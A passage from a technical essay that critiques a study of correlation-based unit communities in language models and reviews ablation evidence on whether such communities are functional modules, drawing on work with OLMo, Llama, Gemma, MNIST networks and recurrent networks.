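This depends only on how well the two partitions agree. With six units in two communities of three, it is 33% if the communities stay the same and 18.5% if two units swap places, although no unit affects any other in either case. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) proves the more general relation behind this. If the matrices U and V record membership in two partitions, then

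‖UUᵀ − VVᵀ‖² = ‖UᵀU‖² + ‖VᵀV‖² − 2‖UᵀV‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With J equal to the identity, K is C(out)ᵀC(in), which takes the place of UᵀV. A larger K then simply means that the partitions are closer together.

Very little agreement between partitions would be enough to produce a z-score of 19.2. In a layer of 4,096 units with 20 equal communities, identical partitions would capture 0.49% of the variance and unrelated ones about 0.027%. A z-score of 19.2 would correspond to only about 0.030%, because random partitions of this many units all capture nearly the same amount.

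Whether this explains the result depends on how the researchers built the comparison:

| Partitions before and after the block | How the random versions are drawn | Effect of the identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Shuffle each one separately | Raises the real score if the partitions agree |
| Different | Shuffle both in the same way | Adds equally to real and random scores |
| The same partition used twice | Shuffle it once | Adds equally to real and random scores |

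Fernando and Guitchounts say only that the random partitions have the same sizes. They also define K in two ways, once with separate partitions for input and output and once with a single partition. If they shuffled the input and output partitions independently, the identity in J could produce a large z-score by itself. Repeating the test on R instead of J would remove the problem, and they already use R for several other analyses.

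#### Many passages may end with the same token

The inputs could also create correlations in a model with random weights. A Hugging Face tutorial prints ten random rows of the WikiText-2 training set. Five end with a full stop, one ends with a colon, three are headings, and one is empty. Every row with text has a line break after the text. A length filter would remove most headings and empty rows, so nearly all the passages probably end with a full stop, or with a line break if the researchers didn't remove the line breaks.

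Before the first block, the residual stream contains information only about the last token, so passages that end with the same token have identical activations. If the passages had only two distinct last tokens, each unit would take only two values, and every pair of units that varied would correlate at 1 or −1. With ten equally common last tokens and random weights, correlations between units would have a standard deviation of 0.33. A unit's twentieth-strongest correlation would be around 0.8, far above the noise cutoff of 0.09 for 1,000 independent samples.

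Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the effect should weaken with depth. But because each block adds to the stream, some of the original pattern may persist. Counting the distinct last tokens would show how serious the problem is. Cutting each passage at a random word would largely remove it.

The untrained baseline shows that communities do not require training, but it does not show whether they come from the wiring, the choice of text, or both. Running the untrained model on random sequences of tokens would help to separate these explanations.

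### Do blocks amplify the units between communities?

The third test, on individual units, gives the best evidence that training matters. Fernando and Guitchounts asked whether blocks respond more strongly to boundary units, their term for units whose edges spread over several communities.

They identified these units with the *participation coefficient*, a measure that Guimerà and Amaral introduced in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*. For unit i, it is

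p(i) = 1 − Σ [k(ic)/k(i)]²

where k(ic) is the total absolute weight of the unit's edges to community c, k(i) is the total absolute weight of all its edges, and the sum covers all communities. A unit with edges to only one community scores 0. A unit whose edges spread evenly over q communities scores 1 − 1/q, which is 0.5 for two communities and 0.95 for twenty.

In each layer, the researchers compared the lengths of the Jacobian columns for the 10% of units with the highest participation and the 10% with the lowest. They expressed the difference between the two group averages as *Cohen's d*, here dividing it by the standard deviation across all units. They estimated significance by shuffling the units 5,000 times and corrected for testing many layers.

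Before training, OLMo's blocks did not respond significantly more to boundary units in any of the 32 layers. They did in 14 layers at step 471,000 and in 24 at the end of training. The median d rose from 0.007 to 0.124 and then to 0.248. In Llama, the effect was significant in 16 of 32 layers, with a median d of 0.131.

These differences are modest. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a d of 0.248 would mean that a randomly chosen boundary unit had a longer column than a randomly chosen low-participation unit about 57% of the time. For Llama's median, it would be about 54%. The number of significant layers also depends on the number of units. With about 410 units in each group, d must exceed roughly 0.14 to be significant even before correction, so a small rise in d across many layers can greatly increase the count. Fernando and Guitchounts similarly treat the OLMo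 counts as a measure of how widely the effect is detectable through the model, not of its strength in any one layer.

Gemma differed from the other models, with a significant positive effect in only 4 of its 42 layers and a significant negative effect in 13. In those 13 layers, which were mostly in the early and middle parts of the model where self-alignment is very low, blocks responded less to boundary units.

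Fernando and Guitchounts argue that in all the trained models, layers with self-alignment below about 0.1 tend to have a negative effect and those above about 0.5 tend to have a positive one. They find this pattern within models as well as between them. But self-alignment generally rises with depth in every model, and many other things that affect the result could rise with depth too. Gemma also differs from the other models in size, architecture and final training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the reversal. The argument would be more convincing if changing a model's self-alignment, without changing its depth, also changed the sign of the effect.

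### Other reasons a unit might count as a boundary unit

The participation coefficient uses absolute weights, so it counts negative edges as connections, even though CPM penalizes grouping units joined by such edges. A unit can therefore have a high participation coefficient without connecting communities.

In the seven-unit graph, with k = 5 and the either-unit rule, CPM at γ = 0.1 groups g with the a units and puts the b units in a separate community.

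| Unit | Weight to its own community | Weight to the other | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 0.49 |
| b3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| g | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

b3 reaches the maximum for two communities, but all its edges to the other community are negative. If we count only positive edges, every unit in the graph scores 0. According to *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020), brain researchers have extended the coefficient to signed edges. Separate scores for positive and negative edges would show whether the language-model result concerns units that join communities or units that oppose them.

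Pedersen, Omidvarnia and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the influence of intramodular connectivity in participation coefficient*, point out that participation coefficients are often high for nodes in small communities and low for nodes in large ones. In a network of 500 airports, eight of the ten highest-scoring airports were in the smallest community, which covered Central and South America. They corrected for this by comparing each node with randomly rewired networks in which it kept the same number of edges. New York, Toronto and Frankfurt then ranked among the highest, which makes more sense because they have many intercontinental flights.

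A unit's number of edges could also be a confounder, although Fernando and Guitchounts do not report a test of this. Their symmetrisation rule gives every unit at least 20 edges and allows hubs to have hundreds. Suppose a layer has 20 equal communities and edges of equal weight that connect to them at random. A unit with k edges would then have an expected participation of

(1 − 1/20)(1 − 1/k)

This is 0.90 for a unit with 20 edges and 0.95 for a hub with 500. The standard deviation among units with 20 edges would be about 0.015, so the hub would score three standard deviations above their average. It would very likely count as a boundary unit even though its edges are random.

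If blocks also respond more strongly to hubs, the third test could give a positive result even if communities play no role. This is plausible, since Zheng and colleagues found that zeroing the hubs of their graphs damaged a model far more than zeroing random units. Untrained OLMo showed no effect, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because training might also make hubs influential. A simple check would be to compare boundary units with other units that have the same number of edges.

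Z-scoring makes correlations independent of the scale of the activations, but the Jacobian still depends on it, because each column gives the response to a fixed change in one coordinate. A change of 0.01 might be large for one residual coordinate and trivial for another. Multiplying each column by the standard deviation of its coordinate would give the response to a typical change instead.

### Four ways of finding communities

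Fernando and Guitchounts repeated the third test with three other detection methods: Infomap on absolute correlations, signed Leiden with γ = 1, and signed Leiden with γ = 2. The two Leiden methods presumably used versions of signed modularity, because correlations can't exceed 1 and CPM with such a high γ would put every unit in its own community.

The table gives the share of layers with a significant positive effect, followed by the median d in brackets:

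| Method | OLMo, untrained | OLMo, step 471,000 | OLMo, final | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infomap | 0% (0.022) | 9.4% (0.046) | 12.5% (0.068) | 46.9% (0.110) |
| Signed Leiden, γ = 1 | 0% (0.013) | 12.5% (0.102) | 25.0% (0.119) | 3.1% (0.027) |
| Signed Leiden, γ = 2 | 0% (−0.008) | 28.1% (0.119) | 37.5% (0.135) | 9.4% (0.054) |
| Signed CPM, γ = 0.001 | 0% (0.007) | 43.8% (0.124) | 75.0% (0.248) | 50.0% (0.131) |

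They conclude that the pattern does not depend on the algorithm, although its size does. This is reasonable for OLMo, because all four methods find nothing before training and more at each later checkpoint.

The claim is much weaker for Llama, where the share of significant layers ranges from 3% to 50%. With signed Leiden at γ = 1, someone studying only Llama would probably have concluded that there was almost no effect. Infomap finds the effect in more layers of Llama than of OLMo, while the other three methods find it in more layers of OLMo.

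Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments, because all four methods use the same samples, Jacobians and pruned graphs. Any problem with final tokens or hubs would affect all of them. Varying k and the dataset would test more of the procedure.

Fernando and Guitchounts say they chose CPM because its partitions were the most stable, which is a better reason than effect size. They add that CPM also gave the largest magnitudes. This is true of the medians for the trained models, but in Llama the mean d was higher with Infomap (0.149) than with CPM (0.116).

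Infomap is also useful here because it uses absolute correlations, so its communities do not depend on the arbitrary signs of residual coordinates. In Llama it finds almost as many significant layers as CPM, which suggests that the signs are not responsible for that result. But in the final version of OLMo it finds the effect in 12.5% of layers, compared with 75% for CPM. Running the sign-flip test on OLMo would show how much of that gap comes from the signs. None of the four methods addresses the choice of axes, which affects both the correlations and the lengths of the Jacobian's columns.

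### What remains untested

Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the effects on individual units are moderate, and that three checkpoints of one model can't show whether longer training strengthens the effect or only spreads it to more layers. They computed all the Jacobians from last-token activations on WikiText-2. They accept that other inputs could change the results, but don't expect this to affect their main findings.

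OLMo is also the only model compared with an untrained version. The claim that training creates the boundary effect therefore rests on one training run, although Llama's result is consistent with it.

The larger gap is that Fernando and Guitchounts did not ablate any community or identify what any community does. A Jacobian describes how a block would respond to a small change in a unit, so it is closer to a causal measurement than a correlation is. But it does not show which predictions depend on a community, or whether the community's members work together.

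A November 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B gives an example of such evidence. Shilov and colleagues also used Leiden with CPM, but they grouped MLP neurons by their joint influence on predictions rather than residual coordinates by correlation. They ran the algorithm at six resolutions, since no single one suits every mechanism, and tested the resulting communities on new text. One community included six neurons, in six different layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured how much removing neurons changed the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. Across passages ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping the six and removing the other MLP neurons in those layers gave a median of only 0.053, though the researchers also kept four neurons that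 were among their layer's most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

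## Whether a community is a functional module

To call a community a functional module, we need causal evidence of how its members affect the network's output. The six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote vowels after "an" passed tests that provide such evidence, but Fernando and Guitchounts did not run these tests on their communities of residual coordinates.

### What to add to correlation

| Criterion | Question | Test |
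|---|---|---|
| Shared effect | Do the members change the output in related ways? | Compare how the output responds to a small change in each unit |
| Necessity | Does the job fail without the group? | Ablate the whole group |
| Sufficiency | Does the job survive without the group's neighbours? | Keep the group and ablate the other units in the same layers |
| Identifiable job | Can we say which inputs depend on the group? | Predict which inputs ablation will affect, then check on new data |

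If ablating a community damages everything a network does, the damage is weak evidence that the community is a functional module. Zeroing the hubs that Zheng and colleagues identified lowered exam accuracy by up to 69.8%, which shows that the model needs the hubs but doesn't show what they do. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* therefore includes *separate modifiability* among its criteria for a module, which means that impairing one module should not affect how another functions.

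Whether a community is sufficient depends on which other parts of the network we leave in place. No group of MLP neurons can predict text without attention, so we have to specify which layers a test of sufficiency covers.

The method of ablation also matters. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations from its average, which could disrupt later layers even if its ordinary variation doesn't affect them. Fixing it at 10 removes only the variation, which is all that a correlation measures. Wang replaced the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads with their averages, while most of the studies below used zeros.

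### Two hard cases

Suppose 50 units copy the same input signal with a little noise, so that they correlate at 0.9, but their outgoing weights are all zero. They form a very clear community, which will pass checks using shuffled data, split halves and different seeds because the correlations are real. But ablating all 50 units doesn't change the network's output. Weights of exactly zero are unusual in a trained network, but some units may have very little effect on later layers.

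Now suppose a network multiplies two numbers using two units that compute squares:

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

Suppose a network multiplies x and y using two hidden units, which compute (x + y)² and (x − y)², and outputs a quarter of the first minus the second. For inputs 6 and 2, the units have activations of 64 and 16, and the output is 12. Removing the second unit changes the output to 16, and removing the first changes it to −4, so the network needs both to multiply correctly. But if x and y are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the two units are also independent. Their correlation is then zero, which gives no basis for grouping them in a correlation graph.

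Correlation can also miss dependence among groups of three or more units. Suppose two units are each active half the time, independently of each other, and a third is active only when exactly one of them is. Every pair of these units has zero correlation, although any two of them determine the third. Lange and colleagues acknowledge such cases as a possible limitation of clustering units by pairwise similarity.

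### Similar inputs, different effects

Lange and colleagues tested whether units that respond to similar inputs also have similar effects on the output. They defined four measures of similarity and used each in a raw and a normalised form. *Upstream* measures compare units by how inputs affect them, and *downstream* measures compare units by how they affect the output.

The last two columns apply the normalised versions to the multiplying pair and to a pair of identical units of which the network uses only one:

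| Measure | Two units are similar if | Direction | Multiplying pair | Identical pair, one unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Their activations vary together over the dataset | Upstream | 0 | 1 |
| Input sensitivity | The same small changes to the input affect both | Upstream | 0 | 1 |
| Output sensitivity | Small changes to either affect the same outputs | Downstream | 1 | 0 |
| Loss Hessian | The effect of one on the training loss depends on the other | Downstream | 1 | 0 |

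The Hessian entry for the multiplying pair assumes a squared-error loss. The normalised covariance is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, so these examples show how much a correlation graph could differ from a graph of effects.

The researchers trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They used 30 settings of three regularisation methods (dropout and two penalties on large weights), which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They discarded 21 networks with less than 80% accuracy, leaving 249, and also analysed 500 untrained networks. For each layer and each measure, they found the communities with the highest modularity. They then compared the communities that different measures gave for the same layer of the same network.

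Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did downstream measures, but the two types agreed little with each other. Training narrowed the gap only slightly. The researchers had expected all the measures to give similar results.

The agreement between the two downstream measures is less informative than it seems, because much of it was already present in the untrained networks. Both measures use the same derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden units, so they would tend to agree whatever the network had learned. Even so, the upstream communities in these networks, which group correlated units, reveal little about which units have similar effects.

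Dropout raised modularity more than either weight penalty did, though Lange and colleagues had again predicted otherwise, expecting it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many units. The number of communities hardly changed. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the units within each community behave almost identically, perhaps so that another unit can supply the same information when training switches one off.

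Copying can raise modularity without changing the number of communities or what they do. For two large communities of equal size, with an average correlation of a inside them and b between them, modularity is a/(a + b) − 1/2. If b is 0.2 and copying raises a from 0.5 to 0.9, modularity rises from 0.21 to 0.32. Copying is therefore a plausible alternative explanation for the extra clustering that Zhang and colleagues found in networks trained with dropout, which they interpreted as a sign of more functional groups.

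MNIST is an easy task, and Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious that the task has a meaningful modular solution. They expect the mismatch to be robust, but its size may differ in a language model.

### Ablating groups in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues measured the effects of whole groups of neurons. They squared the Spearman correlations between neurons and used spectral clustering to divide each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

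Two properties have been used as proxies for whether a group of neurons has a specialised job. A group is *important* if ablating it lowers accuracy, and *coherent* if its neurons respond to related features. One measure of coherence starts by searching for an image that activates the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly activate the whole group, the neurons probably respond to related features.

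For each group, the researchers calculated a percentile p against its random controls, with low values for the most important or coherent groups. They then averaged −ln p over the groups in a network. This average, called the *Fisher statistic*, is about 0.98 if the groups are no different from random ones. It would be about 1.66 if a quarter of the groups ranked above all 19 of their controls and the rest were no different from random ones.

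They also built graphs from the network's weights, which require no data. These are the results when they clustered each network as a whole:

| Network | Importance: correlations | Importance: weights | Coherence: correlations | Coherence: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46 | 2.13 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 2.34 | 1.46 |
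| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.89 | 2.54 | 1.82 | 1.72 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.30 | 1.42 | Not tested | Not tested |

Important groups were therefore more common in the correlation graphs than chance would predict, but the typical group was often unremarkable. Relative to a score of 1 for random groups, correlation groups had an average importance of 0.88 in the fully connected networks, 0.98 in ResNet18 and 1.13 in VGG-16. A few groups were essential and many were dispensable, so even a good Fisher statistic is weak evidence that any particular community is important.

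Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between graphs built from correlations and graphs built from weights, though they had thought weight graphs might do worse because those graphs contain no information about activations. The largest exception is coherence in the CIFAR-10 network, where correlation groups did much better. However, coherence is close to the measure used to select those groups. Neurons that are strongly active on the same images will be easier to activate together with a single image, so the result is only modest evidence that they share a function.

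The researchers ran a more demanding test of whether each group served particular classes. They ablated a group, measured the drop in accuracy for each class, and took the difference between the largest and smallest drops. If a group recognised dogs, for example, this range would be large. In every network, the average range was smaller for these groups than for random ones. The groups may have handled features that many classes share, but the researchers did not identify those features in these experiments. They recommend their method for choosing which groups to investigate further.

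### Opposing communities in recurrent networks

Very small networks provide better evidence that correlation communities can have specific effects. In *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks* (2023), Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues studied networks with 100 recurrent units, whose activations feed back into one another over time. In one task, a network receives two noisy signals and has to choose the one with the higher average. They found four communities using modularity on the correlation matrix. Two responded to the start and end of the trial. The average activity of the other two followed the accumulated difference between the signals, with correlations of 0.78 and −0.86.

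They then cut the connections from one of these two communities to the output:

| Community cut off | Accuracy when signal 1 is higher | Accuracy when signal 2 is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | Nearly 0% | Unaffected |
| Community 2 | High | Nearly 0% |

Tanner and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses each community for a particular decision. The ablation does show that the network uses both communities. But an accuracy near 0% in a two-choice task means the network chose the wrong signal almost every time, whereas guessing would give 50%. Without community 1, it apparently chose signal 2 on nearly every trial and so could no longer compare the signals.

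The two communities therefore don't have separate functions by the criterion of separate modifiability. They carry the same quantity with opposite signs, and the output depends on how they compare. We could just as well call them two halves of one module. An algorithm that separates negatively correlated units will always divide such a module.

In a second experiment, the researchers ablated units one at a time by removing their connections. They measured how far each ablation shifted the network's next state, starting from each state in a grid. Two units have similar effects if these shifts follow a similar pattern across the grid. The similarity of two units' effects correlated with the similarity of their activity at 0.59 in a network trained to remember a "go" or "no-go" signal, and at 0.26 in a network trained on the harder task of comparing signals. Similarity of activity thus accounts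 for about 35% of the variation in the similarity of effects in the first network and 7% in the second. The communities also fitted the pattern of effects better than 1,000 shuffled versions did.

These results are more encouraging than those of Lange and colleagues, perhaps because recurrent units act on one another. Units with similar activity receive similar influences, and in a recurrent network those influences come largely from the same units they act on. The effect was also measured differently, on the network's next state rather than its final decision.

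Tanner and colleagues also ablated connections inside groups in 100 networks, and the damage was mostly limited to one signal. However, they defined those groups by the signs and sizes of the input weights, so this experiment does not directly test correlation communities. In the same study, the random input weights produced correlation communities before training, and untrained OLMo also had such communities.

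### Causal tests in a large language model

Shilov and colleagues built their graph from effects instead of correlations. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by

a = |h × ∂log p(ŷ)/∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation at the last token and p(ŷ) is the probability of the model's most likely next token. The derivative measures how much a small change in the neuron would affect log p(ŷ). Multiplying it by h estimates how much log p(ŷ) would change if we set the neuron to zero. A very active neuron that the prediction does not depend on therefore gets a score near zero.

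As a check, they looked for neurons that earlier research had linked to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included 61% of those linked to numerical addition and 93% of those linked to questions about weekdays.

The researchers connected neurons that repeatedly ranked in the top five of their layers on the same prompts, then ran Leiden with CPM. They used high resolutions, from 32 to 1,024, because the edge weights are z-scores rather than correlations. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which had high scores on more than 20% of prompts.

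They tested the communities on about ten million new prompts by comparing the model's predictions before and after three interventions:

| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons in the chosen layers except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons in the chosen layers except the community and the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |

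With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.7 corresponds to a prediction with a probability of 100% falling to about 50%, and 0.2 to one falling to about 82%. The test of layer necessity is needed because, if the chosen layers contributed nothing to a prediction, keeping any group of neurons in them would trivially preserve it.

The "an" community shows what a well-supported job looks like. Across all its layers, the community passed the three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in "an". That alone would not show that the community matters for "an" in general, since the researchers had selected prompts on which it passed. They therefore sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without regard to the tests and examined six of its neurons, which are spread over six layers:

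| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All except the always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Setting six random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The community contains only six of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers, but removing it did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, possibly because some of the remaining neurons make other words more likely. The model still made a few of the predictions without the community, such as "example" after "to give you an", which it can apparently complete as a fixed phrase.

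Other communities determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", copy a name from earlier in the text or help with addition. In a sentence about sorting ten cards into envelopes, the model expected "are" to follow "there", but it switched to "is" when the researchers removed a community of nine neurons. The researchers used a language model to classify the communities. The largest class, 42.3% of them, completes common phrases. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of communities but 15.3% of the explained prompts. These labels are less reliable than the ablation results, and the researchers warn that some may be wrong or too broad.

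A prompt counts as explained if some community passes all three tests in at least one layer:

| Requirement | Share of prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, with no more than 16 neurons in the community | 6.7% |

A community that "explains" a prompt accounts only for what certain MLP layers contribute to one prediction, because the other layers and all the attention heads keep working. Each community also has many chances to pass, because the researchers tested every run of consecutive entries in its list of layers. A community with neurons in ten layers has 55 such runs. Random groups had the same chances and explained about 3% of prompts, so roughly seven of the communities' ten percentage points depend on having the right neurons together.

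### Choosing neurons by activation alone

Shilov and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, with one million prompts, that bears more directly on correlation graphs. They changed how they chose the top five neurons in each layer and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The table gives the share of prompts explained by the first 10,000 communities:

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
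|---|---|
| Activation × derivative (the main score) | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × derivative | 9.04% |
| Derivative only | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation only | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Communities of neurons that were highly active together did no better than shuffled communities. Using information about effects more than tripled the share of prompts explained.

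This experiment tests the co-occurrence of highly active neurons, not Pearson graphs. It uses only the top five of the 14,336 neurons in a layer on each prompt. A Pearson correlation uses the activations on every sample, so it can detect two neurons that rise and fall together even if neither is ever among the most active. It also distinguishes positive from negative activations, while the scores in this experiment use only their size.

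The comparison with shuffled communities also doesn't separate how well a score selects neurons from how well it groups them. The researchers made the shuffled communities by swapping neurons between communities found with the main score, so they still contained influential neurons. Activation might have done badly because it selects neurons with little influence, even if it groups neurons well. To test this, we could take the neurons that the main score selected, group them by Pearson correlation and run the same three tests. Until someone does this, the result is a good reason to doubt that correlation communities in language models would pass causal tests, but it doesn't directly show that they would fail.

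### Topic prediction and fine-tuning

Two other studies of language models use the word "module" but test something weaker than necessity or sufficiency. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) jointly divided the neurons and input texts of three Qwen2.5 models into groups, so that each group of neurons is strongly active on its own group of texts. Their score multiplies the average activation within these pairs by a term that favours groups of similar size.

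To evaluate the modules, Yu and colleagues averaged the activations in each one and trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from these averages. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.7% for groups found by k-means, a standard clustering method. This shows that the modules carry information about topic, but not that the model uses it. The 50 unused units in the first hard case could pass the same test. Yu and colleagues also present a chart in which each group of neurons is most active on its matching texts, but their algorithm searches for this pattern.

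Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped larger components of Llama models. They pruned the models for different datasets to see which components mattered for each dataset, linked the datasets to cognitive skills, and looked for communities of components associated with similar skills. They then *fine-tuned* (further trained) the models, updating only the community associated with a skill.

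Fine-tuning the matching community changed its weights more than fine-tuning random components did, but did not clearly improve accuracy over fine-tuning random sets of the same size. Fine-tuning all the components gave the highest accuracy. These results count against using communities to decide which parts of a model to train. They are weaker evidence about what the communities do, because a model may learn a skill in components that did not previously perform it. These communities also don't come from correlations between units, so the results bear only indirectly on signed correlation graphs.

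### Why ablating one neuron can mislead

Suppose six units each add 1 to a sum, and the next layer acts if the sum is at least 3. Removing any one, two or three of the units changes nothing, but removing all six stops the next layer from acting. If we ablated the units one at a time, we would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

The "an" community behaves much like this. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which it passed the tests and tried all 64 subsets of its six neurons, with the other ordinary MLP neurons in those layers set to zero. The neurons are labelled here by layer:

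| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 performs most of the group's function when all the other neurons in the group are removed, yet removing it alone from the full group has almost no effect. Its contribution depends on which other neurons are present, so no single number describes its importance.

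This problem is especially serious for correlation communities, because near-copies correlate strongly and the algorithm tends to group them. Ablating a whole community avoids the problem only if that community contains all the copies. If two communities can each do the same job, ablating either one alone will have little effect, so we would have to ablate both together. The number of combinations grows quickly, from 64 subsets for six neurons to more than a million for twenty.

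A group can also depend almost entirely on one member. In a community of seven neurons that copies names from earlier text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating the whole group would have shown that the group was necessary but not that one neuron was critical, so it is worth testing some subsets as well as the whole group.

### Neurons with more than one role

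All these methods have a further problem if a neuron has several jobs. Suppose five units have activation x and do one job, five others have activation y and do another, and an eleventh has activation x + y and contributes to both. If x and y are independent and have equal variance, the two groups are uncorrelated, but the shared unit correlates at 0.71 with all ten other units.

CPM can't represent this correctly at any resolution:

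| Resolution γ | Best partition |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | All eleven units together |
| 0.12 to 0.71 | Two groups, with the shared unit in either one |
| 0.71 to 1 | Two groups, with the shared unit alone |

At 0.001, the value that Fernando and Guitchounts used, a single shared unit is enough to merge two unrelated groups. At intermediate values, the shared unit fits equally well in both groups, so sampling noise or the algorithm's random choices determine which one it is assigned to.

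This error makes ablation results misleading even when the ablations are carried out correctly. If the algorithm puts the shared unit with the x units, ablating that community damages both jobs, so the community appears less specialised than it is. Ablating the y community leaves the shared unit in place, so the y community appears less necessary than it is.

There is some evidence that community membership changes with the task. Tanner and colleagues trained one recurrent network on both of their tasks and could tell which task it was performing from the community assignments alone. Liu, Khona and colleagues note in *Growing Brains* that groups based on activity in recurrent networks can depend on the input and may be short-lived. A single partition calculated from a mixed dataset averages over these differences, so it may describe an arrangement that the network never uses on any one input.

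Yu and colleagues deliberately assign each neuron to one module, which they treat as its main function, and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards. Shilov and colleagues list disjoint communities as a limitation of their method, because some neurons may belong in more than one group. They partly avoid this by combining the communities from six resolutions, so a neuron can belong to a different group at each one. The best single resolution explained 5.7% of prompts, compared with 10.3% for all six. Some of that improvement comes from having communities of more sizes, so it doesn't measure how many neurons have several roles.

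An algorithm that allows overlapping communities could place the shared unit in both groups. We would still need to check that the unit contributes to both jobs, for example by ablating each group, restoring only the shared unit, and measuring how much performance on that group's job recovers.
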